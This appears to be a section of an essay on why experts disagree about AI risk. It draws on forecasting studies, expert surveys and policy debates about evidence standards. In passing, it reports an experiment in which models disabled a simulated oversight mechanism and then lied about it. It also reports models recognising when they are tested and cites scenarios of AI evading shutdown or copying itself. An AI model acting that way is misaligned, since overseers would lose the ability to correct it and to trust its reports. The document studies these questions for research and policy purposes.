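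A simple rule captures the idea. Suppose a precaution costs $C$ and would prevent a loss $L$ that otherwise has probability $p$. Doing nothing costs $pL$ on average, so the precaution is worth its cost when

$$pL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Imagine two advisers to an AI company who agree there is a 2% chance that criminals will use its new model to shut down a power grid. Delaying the release for six months would fix the problem and cost $1 billion. One adviser counts only repairs and lost business, which come to $20 billion. On that estimate, a delay is worth its cost only if the chance of an attack is above 1/20, or 5%, so this adviser would release the model now. The other adviser also counts the people who would die without heating or hospital equipment, and puts the loss at $200 billion. That lowers the threshold to 0.5%, so this adviser would wait.

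The first adviser might well say there isn't enough evidence of danger, and the second that there is plenty, even though they have the same evidence and draw the same probability from it. This can also happen with present harms. A researcher who thinks a wrongful arrest is a grave injustice will accept weaker evidence of bias than a police chief would as a reason for a city to stop using facial recognition.

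### From court files to laboratory tests

Evidence of present harms usually comes from cases and measurements. Robert Williams's wrongful arrest has a date, a place and a victim who can describe it. An auditor can give a hiring program pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, then count how often the program favors one name over the other.

This evidence is often less complete than it sounds. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, say that people are clearly using AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but that systematic data on how often this happens and how severe it is are limited. Measurements can also conflict. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites both a relative fall of roughly 15% in the employment of young American workers in jobs exposed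 to AI and Danish data that show almost no effect.

For anticipated catastrophic harms, researchers rely on theory, extrapolation and laboratory demonstrations. One theoretical argument is that developers can only train an AI system on a rough stand-in for what they want, so a very capable system might pursue the stand-in in ways that harm people. Researchers also extrapolate from trends, such as the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which has been doubling every few months. In one demonstration, described by Bengio and colleagues, an AI agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. In another experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements about having done so.

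A sceptic can reply that the researchers set up their experiments in ways that strongly encouraged the bad behaviour, and that trends can change. Bengio and colleagues concede that the evidence can't yet show whether such behaviour would grow into a real loss of control. But they also report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

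Experts also disagree about which past events are relevant. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to compare the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, including the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun pointed out that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy didn't dispute this, but answered that nobody gets a second chance with an existential risk, so a history of recoverable mistakes is a poor guide. Across the podcast's debates on existential risk, current facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the underlying disagreements. The guests aren't a sample of the two research communities, and the study didn't measure evidence standards, but the pattern suggests that documenting more facts would not be enough to settle the disagreement.

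### The case for requiring observed harm

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collect several demands for stronger evidence, though they think the bar is often too high. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, arguing that policy must rest on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wants regulators to first establish AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Some people also demand stronger evidence of present harms. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre on technology and geopolitics, said there had been no "massive evidence" of AI discrimination and called policy on it a solution in search of a problem.

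In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from political legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that if the justification is a probability, somebody has to be able to explain where it came from.

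An insurer can explain the probability of a car accident by pointing to thousands of similar drivers, but human extinction by AI has no such comparison group. Astronomers have never seen a giant asteroid hit the Earth, but they can estimate the risk because they have observed many small impacts and understand the physics that links them to large ones. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how technology and governments will develop. Estimates of the risk of extinction by AI therefore rest on the forecaster's judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

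Could a good track record make up for the missing explanation? They show why it can't, with two imaginary forecasters. One always knows the true probability of an event. The other does too, but never gives a figure below 1%, and so may exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only 1% of them. On those events, under a common scoring rule based on logarithms, the better forecaster gains an average of roughly 0.01 points. The overall advantage is therefore about 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001 points per forecast. Luck in an average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, $N$, so telling the two apart takes roughly

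$$N \sim \left(\frac{1}{0.0001}\right)^2 = 100{,}000{,}000$$

forecasts. With another popular rule, the Brier score, it takes about a trillion.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it and because a high estimate can signal commitment in the AI safety community. They also worry that multiplying an unreliable probability by billions of lives would make even a 1% risk seem to justify halting AI development. They would rather governments chose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and relied on forecasts of nearer-term developments, such as AI's economic effects, on which forecasters can build a track record.

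This is a strong argument against treating any particular estimate as a measurement. It shows that nobody can check whether 1% is too high, not that 1% is too high. The same ignorance also weakens one of their own conclusions, that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They leave that claim for a later essay, and no track record or comparison group supports it either.

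### When waiting is the mistake

If policymakers act only on observed harm, they will always act too late to prevent an extinction. Less extreme harms raise a milder version of this problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that don't work or that do damage, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. The United Nations panel, whose report covers both present harms and possible catastrophes, considers the same dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Pandemic modellers and specialists in evidence-based medicine have argued over much the same choice.

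A clean record can also be misleading. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before the 1986 launch that killed its crew. A shuttle with a 28% chance of failing on each flight would still complete nine in a row about one time in twenty. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 flights without an accident.

Casper and colleagues add that the available evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to insult a demographic group, but the subtler associations that remain are much harder to detect. Both gaps can hide present harms as easily as future ones, so AI ethics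 researchers also have reason to resist a very high standard of evidence.

The tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. Casper and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI policy, and note that five of the 17 people who wrote one prominent call for evidence-based policy had company ties that the article did not disclose. The comparison is fair as a warning about motives. But studies had already linked smoking to disease in large numbers of people when tobacco companies were asking for more proof, and there is no comparable evidence for human extinction by AI. People on both sides of the AI debate also have commercial ties, since the heads of three leading AI companies signed the 2023 extinction statement.

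Their distinction between two kinds of rule is more useful. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, for instance by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they work, for instance by making them register large models, report serious incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. They argue that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban but is a reason to bring in reporting rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. The action threshold leads to the same conclusion, because reporting places little burden on developers, so $C$ is small and a low probability is enough to justify it. Casper and colleagues listed 15 such measures and judged that by February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) again recommends that policymakers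 set up reporting by leading developers to generate evidence.

The two sides disagree less about measures like these than their slogans suggest. The call for evidence-based policy that Casper and colleagues criticise sets a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. Its lead author, Rishi Bommasani, helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as did Casper and Kapoor, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. The two sides still disagree mostly about whether anything short of observed harm could justify an expensive restriction.

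### A 0.12% chance of eight billion deaths

The sceptical forecasters mentioned earlier put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.12%. If that catastrophe killed everyone now alive, the expected number of deaths would be

$$0.0012 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 9{,}600{,}000$$

That averages about 130,000 deaths a year over the rest of this century. Malaria kills several times as many, so a person could accept the figure and still put malaria first, but would find it much harder to call the risk from AI low. Anyone who does call it low must distrust such numbers, reject expected value as a guide, or doubt that anything useful can be done.

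A critic may object that 0.12% is only what a forecaster writes down for something that seems very unlikely. If the true chance is one in a million, the expected death toll is 8,000. Narayanan and Kapoor take roughly this view, and the sceptical forecasters also doubted arguments with many theoretical steps.

Someone who rejects expected value may accept the 0.12% estimate but refuse to multiply it by eight billion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the multiplication to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. The comparison is weaker here because eight billion is finite and 0.12% is not tiny by public safety standards.

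Doubt that the risk can be reduced raises the threshold instead. If a precaution removes only a fraction $e$ of the risk, it is worth its cost when $p > C/(eL)$. A programme that removed one part in 100,000 of the 0.12% risk would save 96 lives on average, so it would be a good use of $1 million but a poor use of $1 billion.

These positions lead to the same ranking but depend on different claims. A convincing theory of how AI systems could escape control might persuade the person who distrusts the number. It would do little to persuade the person who rejects expected value, and it would not persuade the person who doubts the remedies unless it also suggested one that worked.

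### Describing ignorance without a single probability

Experts may disagree partly because they are asked for a single number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, imagines a die with three visible sides, one marked with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides. Only one side is certain to have a star, so the *Belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. All three hidden sides could also have stars, so the *Plausibility* is 4/6. Someone asked for a probability might answer 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. All three answers are reasonable, and the gap between Belief and Plausibility shows how much the person doesn't know.

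For AI, Lohn suggests asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe ($F$) and against one ($A$). The remainder is ignorance ($I$), so the three add up to 1. Belief is $F$, Plausibility is $F + I$, and the implied probability is $F/(F + A)$. Lohn uses invented values to show how two groups could reach probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, close to the figures that sceptical and concerned forecasters have given.

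| Group | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Implied probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | about 50% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | about 99.9% |

Both groups in the table find the evidence for catastrophe equally weak, but the sceptics think there is good evidence against it, while the concerned group thinks very little is known either way. If real experts resembled these groups, examining the reasons for expecting things to turn out well might be more useful than producing more laboratory demonstrations of bad behaviour. Nobody knows whether real experts do resemble them, because nobody has asked forecasters for these figures.

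The method has drawbacks, most of which Lohn acknowledges. Different rules for combining experts' views can give different results. In one of Lohn's examples, two standard rules give similar Beliefs of 3% and 4%, but Plausibilities of 32% and 4%. The inputs are also guesses, so Narayanan and Kapoor could repeat most of their objections. And a decision-maker still has to choose whether to compare Belief or Plausibility with $C/L$, which means deciding how cautious to be when nobody knows much. If the threshold is 1%, a decision-maker who uses the concerned group's Belief would not act, while one who uses its Plausibility would act at once.

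### Are evidence standards separate from values?

In the model of how experts weigh a harm, the evidence standard was a separate test that a harm had to pass before its weight counted. Inductive risk makes that separation doubtful, because the threshold $C/L$ depends on the size of the loss, $L$, and so on whose losses a person counts. If someone includes the hundred trillion future people in Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, their $L$ is 12,500 times as large as it would be if they counted only people now alive, and their threshold is 1/12,500 as high. A longtermist might then act on evidence that others consider absurdly thin, even though they all interpret it the same way.

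In the classic reply to Rudner, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this and answered that settling on a probability already means accepting a hypothesis. Philosophers still argue about whether Rudner was right in principle; Dressel, for one, questions whether inductive risk rules out value-free science even for an ideal scientist. In practice, AI researchers face judgments much like those in Douglas's example of the liver slides. Someone who tests models for deception has to decide whether a doubtful answer was a lie or a mistake, and the reported rate of deception depends on that decision.

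Narayanan and Kapoor's position also openly includes a value judgement. They put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom, so they examine why estimates might be too high but not why they might be too low. Their point about comparison groups doesn't depend on that judgement. A person who cared enormously about future generations could still accept that nobody has a sound basis for saying 1% rather than 0.01%.

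Researchers could try to separate distrust of a type of evidence from concern about the burden of precautions by keeping the type of evidence the same and changing the stakes. They might show experts a trend and a laboratory result that support a trivial prediction, such as how long people will wait on customer-service lines in 2035, and then equally strong evidence of the same kinds for a prediction of catastrophe. An expert who dismisses both probably distrusts such evidence in general. One who accepts the first but dismisses the second may be thinking about the burden of the precautions.

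Researchers could also vary the subject matter while keeping the kind of evidence the same. Kasirzadeh's story of AI weakening a society until it collapses is about as long and as untested as many stories about a superintelligent system seizing control. An expert who finds one persuasive and calls the other science fiction is probably not applying an evidence standard.

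## Do experts expect different things to happen?

The concerned forecasters who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and the sceptics who put it at 0.12% spent eight weeks in 2023 trying to find out why they disagreed. Neither group persuaded the other, but the project produced unusually detailed evidence about what each group expects AI to do and what might change their minds.

Whether a gap that large changes anyone's priorities depends on how bad they think the catastrophe would be. In the earlier model with neutral weights, the wrongful benefit cuts scored 10. A catastrophe with a probability of 20% outranks them if its size is more than 50, while one with a probability of 0.12% outranks them if its size is more than about 8,300. The two forecasters therefore rank the harms differently only if the catastrophe's size is between those two numbers.

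Most of the evidence on forecasts comes from AI researchers, experienced forecasters and public figures, so it is more relevant to the dispute than experiments on students are. But none of the main studies set out to recruit AI ethics researchers.

### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration they ran in April and May 2023. In this method, opponents work together on a fair test of their dispute, and each must show they can state the other's case without caricature. A journal version of the paper appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

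The project followed a 2022 tournament that compared the forecasts of specialists with those of superforecasters, generalists with a highly accurate record on short-range questions. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments about AI.

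The follow-up was therefore small and intensive. All 11 sceptics had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. To find them, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

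Both groups were forecasting the probability of human extinction, or of a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stayed below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. At the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, so the groups still didn't overlap.

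Even this small change was due in good part to the news. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited how governments and the public reacted to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the rest of the gap, since in a closing survey each group listed the other's best arguments much as the other group did. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and summarising an argument is easier than appreciating why others find it convincing, but 80 hours is far more than most critics of either side have spent on its arguments.

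Experts in other fields can be stubborn too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said they or their adversary had updated their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Why the best shared crux would close so little of the gap

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Almost all of those they went on to test were events that might happen by 2030. The participants forecast 33 of them in about ten minutes each and four at greater length. For each one they gave the chance that it would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did. The organisers then worked out the missing number from a rule of probability:

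$$p = c\,p_1 + (1-c)\,p_0$$

Here $p$ is a person's present forecast of catastrophe, $c$ is the chance that the event happens, $p_1$ is the forecast they would make if it did, and $p_0$ is the forecast they would make if it didn't.

The rule limits how far anyone can expect to change their mind. A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't also think there is a 20% chance of being persuaded to say 1%, because 20% of 1% is 0.2%, which is already higher than their current estimate.

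The organisers gave each crux two scores. Its value of information is how much a person expects the answer to change their own forecast. Its value of discrimination is how much, on average, the answer should narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. Both scores use logarithms, because moving from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than moving from 15% to 18%.

The best shared crux concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Would METR or a similar group conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being shut down "in the wild"? Among the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, this was the strongest shared crux for 49. The pair with the middle score, whom the organisers call Yael and Blake, gave these forecasts:

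| | Chance of such a finding | Catastrophe, present forecast | Catastrophe if METR finds the abilities | Catastrophe if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake (sceptical) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Evidence of dangerous abilities would push these two further apart, since Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They would move closer only if METR found nothing. The organisers combined the pair's two estimates of the chance of a finding into a single figure of 22.2%, which gives an expected gap of

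$$0.222 \times 30.3 + 0.778 \times 19.2 \approx 21.7$$

That is about one point less than the present gap. On the organisers' logarithmic score, the reduction is 5.35%.

The expected convergence is so small partly because of arithmetic. By the rule above, the forecasts that a person might make later average out to the one they make now. If Yael and Blake agreed on how likely the finding was, they would therefore expect the gap between them to stay the same on average. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points using Yael's 31.5% probability of the finding, but falls to 20.9 using Blake's 15%. It falls only because Blake thinks it more likely than Yael does that METR will find nothing and Yael will lower her forecast.

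The 5% figure averages over results that haven't come in yet, so it doesn't measure how much evidence could ever matter. If METR found nothing by 2030, this pair's gap would shrink by 15%. The organisers also scored the cruxes one at a time, without asking how people would react if several surprising things happened together. In addition, 2030 was only seven years into a 77-year period.

Learning whether AI had solved novel mathematics problems would have made little difference to either group's forecasts of catastrophe, and the median participant in each group wouldn't have changed their forecast at all if American economic growth averaged 4% a year. The participants did disagree strongly over whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned median was 43%, the sceptical median was 2%, and the two groups' forecasts didn't overlap. But settling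 that question might not bring the groups closer together, because participants drew opposite conclusions from such growth. Ten of the 22 thought it would make catastrophe more likely, and eight thought it would do the opposite. Some thought AI that productive would have to be under control, while others took it as a sign of dangerous power.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The sceptics and the concerned group both thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. Their median forecasts were 90% and 88%, respectively.

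The groups disagreed about what would follow. Many sceptics expected that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They doubted that an AI system would have any particular reason to kill everyone, and thought it would be hard to do because some people live in very remote places. Concerned participants replied that an AI system could have a reason to kill people without hating them. Whatever its goal, it might be easier to achieve with the resources people now use and with nobody able to interfere. They added that the system wouldn't need robots if it could bribe, blackmail or persuade people to act for it.

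The organisers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said never. Not everyone thought such a change would be bad.

A participant then suggested asking about other harms and later dates. The broader set of bad outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in well-being that would leave people rating their lives below 4 out of 10 on average.

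| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned median | Sceptical median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| Over 60% of people killed within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any of the broader set before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Any of the broader set by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

Rosenberg and colleagues emphasise that the two groups differ on when the danger would come. The concerned group gave the broader set of outcomes a 35% chance before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% after that. The sceptics' estimates rose over the same periods, from 7.6% to 12% and then 20%. 80,000 Hours concluded in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. A sceptic who expects the danger to come after 2200 could fully agree about how bad it would be and still see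 little reason to work on it now.

But the 40% and 30% reflect both a longer period and a broader set of harms. Measured as a ratio, most of the convergence comes from the broader set, which reduces the gap from 167-fold to less than fivefold even with the date kept at 2100. In percentage points, however, the gap grows from 20 for existential catastrophe to 27 for the broader set before 2100, and falls to 10 only over the longer period. The sceptics were also more worried than the headline forecasts suggest. They gave a 4% chance that people's misuse of AI would make human life miserable by 2100, twice the concerned group's figure.

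### Where podcast guests' arguments part

Most experts argue in words rather than writing down probabilities as forecasters do. In the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues (2025, revised September 2026), two language models separately labelled each premise of a guest's argument as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a value or a definition. A third model reconciled their answers.

For existential risk, the models compared each of 87 optimistic conclusions with each of 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. They classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory, then looked for the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the speakers settled the others. One root disagreement between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy was whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four of their other disagreements followed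 from it. The models found no clash of values, because both speakers treated extinction as unacceptable.

The table shows each type's share of disagreements, with its share of the premises in brackets. If guests were equally likely to disagree about every premise, the two numbers would match.

| Type of claim | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
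| Forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Values | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

Definitions account for the remainder. The 33.4% for companionship counts all disagreements over values, while the other figures count only root disagreements.

About two-thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk are about causes or forecasts. That fits the forecasting project, where participants disagreed both about what would happen and about what it would lead to. The root disagreements on jobs are much the same, though an even larger share are about forecasts. Most optimists expect new work to replace the old, as it has before, while some pessimists think AI breaks that pattern because it can do mental work too.

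The disagreement about AI companionship was over values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, said that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her measurements, but he thought real human contact was preferable, which no survey of lonely people could settle. Across the guests, values and definitions were each a source of disagreement more often than expected from their share of the premises. But the comparison covers only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and the excess for values could plausibly be anything from −5 to +21 percentage points, so it may be due to chance.

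The podcast is an unusual sample because its host chooses the guests and mostly interviews people about science and technology, which favours arguments about mechanisms. The large number of pairs also adds less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would, because each conclusion appears in dozens of them, though Koçak's team allowed for that in its margins of error. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, but they were checking how well the models had extracted the arguments, which is easier than deciding why two people disagree.

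A more serious worry is that people often leave their values unstated. The models inferred 42.5% of the value premises from the rest of what a speaker said. Koçak and colleagues reply that their comparison includes these inferred values. They add that the adversarial collaboration also found little moral conflict, even though months of discussion would have given participants ample opportunity to reveal hidden values. The first reply is reasonable if the models' inferences were accurate. The second is weaker, because the participants were answering a question about probability, and people can discuss how likely extinction is for a long time without saying how much it matters compared with something else.

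### Tool or agent

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, professional experience or publications in machine learning. Their views tended to form two clusters. People in the "controllable tool" cluster thought that future AI systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a system that misbehaved, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

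The same division appears in the other two studies. Many of the sceptical forecasters expected AI to remain a tool, with effects like those of the internet. On the podcast, six optimistic arguments relied on the idea that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it, whereas 14 pessimistic ones described a system with goals that leave no place for humans. This looks like a good candidate for a deep crux. It is partly a causal question about whether training a system to be very capable tends to give it aims its developers didn't choose.

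Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Gap between safety researchers and academics, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.0 |
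| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 1.0 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.4 |
| We can always turn off AI systems that misbehave | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.2 |
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 0.5 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 0.3 |

Forty-two percent of all respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. That item combines a forecast of how far away AGI is with a judgment about whether something so distant deserves worry. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 could agree because they discount the future, or disagree because they think preparation will take decades. The statement about existing methods better isolates what people expect, and the gap there was about as large.

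Oddly, the statements that best define the two clusters did not divide the professions very much. Academics were nearly as likely as safety researchers to expect AI to develop self-preservation drives, but they were much more confident that people could switch it off. So the professions may disagree less about whether AI will have goals than about whether people could stop it. The forecasters argued over a similar question when they discussed how well society would respond.

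These comparisons rest on very few safety researchers. They made up 9.3% of the sample, and most came through a single fellowship programme. All their averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered, and an average from seven people could easily be off by half a point. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and those with strong opinions were probably more likely to respond. The clusters are also only loose tendencies. Since 43% of respondents thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have thought both.

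Field suspects that much scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Only 21% of respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The causation could also run the other way, if people who are already worried read more about safety. Respondents' answers barely changed when Field gave them short passages to read, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, but five minutes of reading is a weak test. The sceptical forecasters' estimate was still 0.12% after 80 hours of argument, which is much stronger evidence that unfamiliarity isn't the main problem, at least for people like them.

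### From forecasts to priorities

This evidence strongly suggests that experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is mainly because they expect different things to happen, for different reasons. There is less support for the idea that forecasts explain why some researchers put present harms first, because none of the studies compared those researchers with people who put catastrophe first.

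The sceptical forecasters don't represent AI ethics researchers well. Most were generalists whom the organisers chose for their low forecasts and good reasoning, and several were quite worried about AI. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. These studies don't show whether AI ethics researchers such as Timnit Gebru or Margaret Mitchell would forecast above or below the sceptics' median.

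Koçak's team did look at present-day concerns, but it paired optimists with pessimists on each topic separately. An ethics researcher and a safety researcher who were both pessimistic about jobs and extinction would never be paired, even if they strongly disagreed about which problem to fund. The exchange closest to this split may be the one between Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the investor Ray Dalio. Both expected AI to eliminate jobs. Of their four root disagreements, two were about causes, such as whether the gains would spread, and two were about values, including whether a change that helps people on average still calls for urgent action to help those it harms.

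One of Field's respondents thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another expected catastrophe to come from slow damage to society, through fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. A questionnaire about AGI might miss both views and record these respondents only as doubting that AI will run out of control.

A direct test would be to ask AI ethics and AI safety researchers for their forecasts and have them rank their spending priorities, then have them rank the priorities again supposing that the other group's forecasts were right. Researchers whose rankings changed would have been relying on a forecast, while the rest would have other reasons, such as an obligation to people whom AI has already wronged. Participants would have to take the supposition seriously, which is hard when they find the forecast absurd.

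Forecasts may themselves depend on how people frame the question. One concerned participant noticed that sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while people who are worried list the things that must go right for it to survive. With invented numbers, suppose extinction needs five things to go wrong, each with a 25% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of extinction is then

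$$0.25^5 \approx 0.1\%$$

Now suppose instead that survival needs five things to go right, each with a 95% chance. The chance of extinction becomes

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

In both sets, the number for each step looks modest, and the combined results are close to where the two groups started. The two lists can't both be right about the same future, but a person may settle on one of them before considering any evidence about AI.

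The wording of a question can have a similar effect. Suppose sceptics hear a question about whether Lohn's half-hidden die *will* show a star, and worried people hear one about whether it *could*. They would seem to disagree about the die even though they had seen the same sides of it.

Forecasts also changed when participants had more time to think. The organisers asked what chance of catastrophe they would forecast if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the median answer among concerned participants was 37%. When the organisers asked again and allowed an hour, the median fell to 17%, lower than the group's forecast before considering the scenario, because the group now saw the events as a useful warning. Nobody has shown that people can forecast accurately over 77 years, let alone predict how hypothetical events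 would change their forecasts.

The reasons people give may also not be the ones that persuaded them. Several concerned participants became less worried when governments began to pay attention to AI, although the group had often said that particular new policies would do little to change their views. This suggests that their forecasts responded to events and didn't just signal which group they belonged to. But each group also said that the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves had changed their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put extinction by AI at 5% or more. The concerned group's was whether at least three of five named researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, would halve their estimates of catastrophe. If that happened, the median concerned participant's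 estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs.

Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably not conformity, because when people whose reasoning one trusts change their minds, it is a sign that they have seen something new. It still means that the same announcement could greatly change one group's forecasts without affecting the other's, depending on who made it.

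## Do separate research communities sustain the divide?

Separate research communities could keep a disagreement going after its original cause is gone. Suppose two students begin with the same mild worry about AI. One joins a group that audits hiring software, and the other a group that tests models for deception. Five years later, most of each student's colleagues share their group's priorities, and changing sides would mean losing collaborators and perhaps a salary.

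AI safety has built much of what a separate research community needs. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways its ideas develop and spread: online community-building (career advising and web forums), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building an intellectual community outside universities, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. There is little comparable research on AI ethics, so it's hard to say which community is more closed.

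Most of the evidence on separation comes from experts' own publications. These show what researchers do, but not why they do it.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 216 keywords typical of either AI ethics or AI safety. They used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. If a paper's keywords all came from one field, they labelled it purely ethics or purely safety, and they labelled the remaining 9.5% mixed. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers, then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

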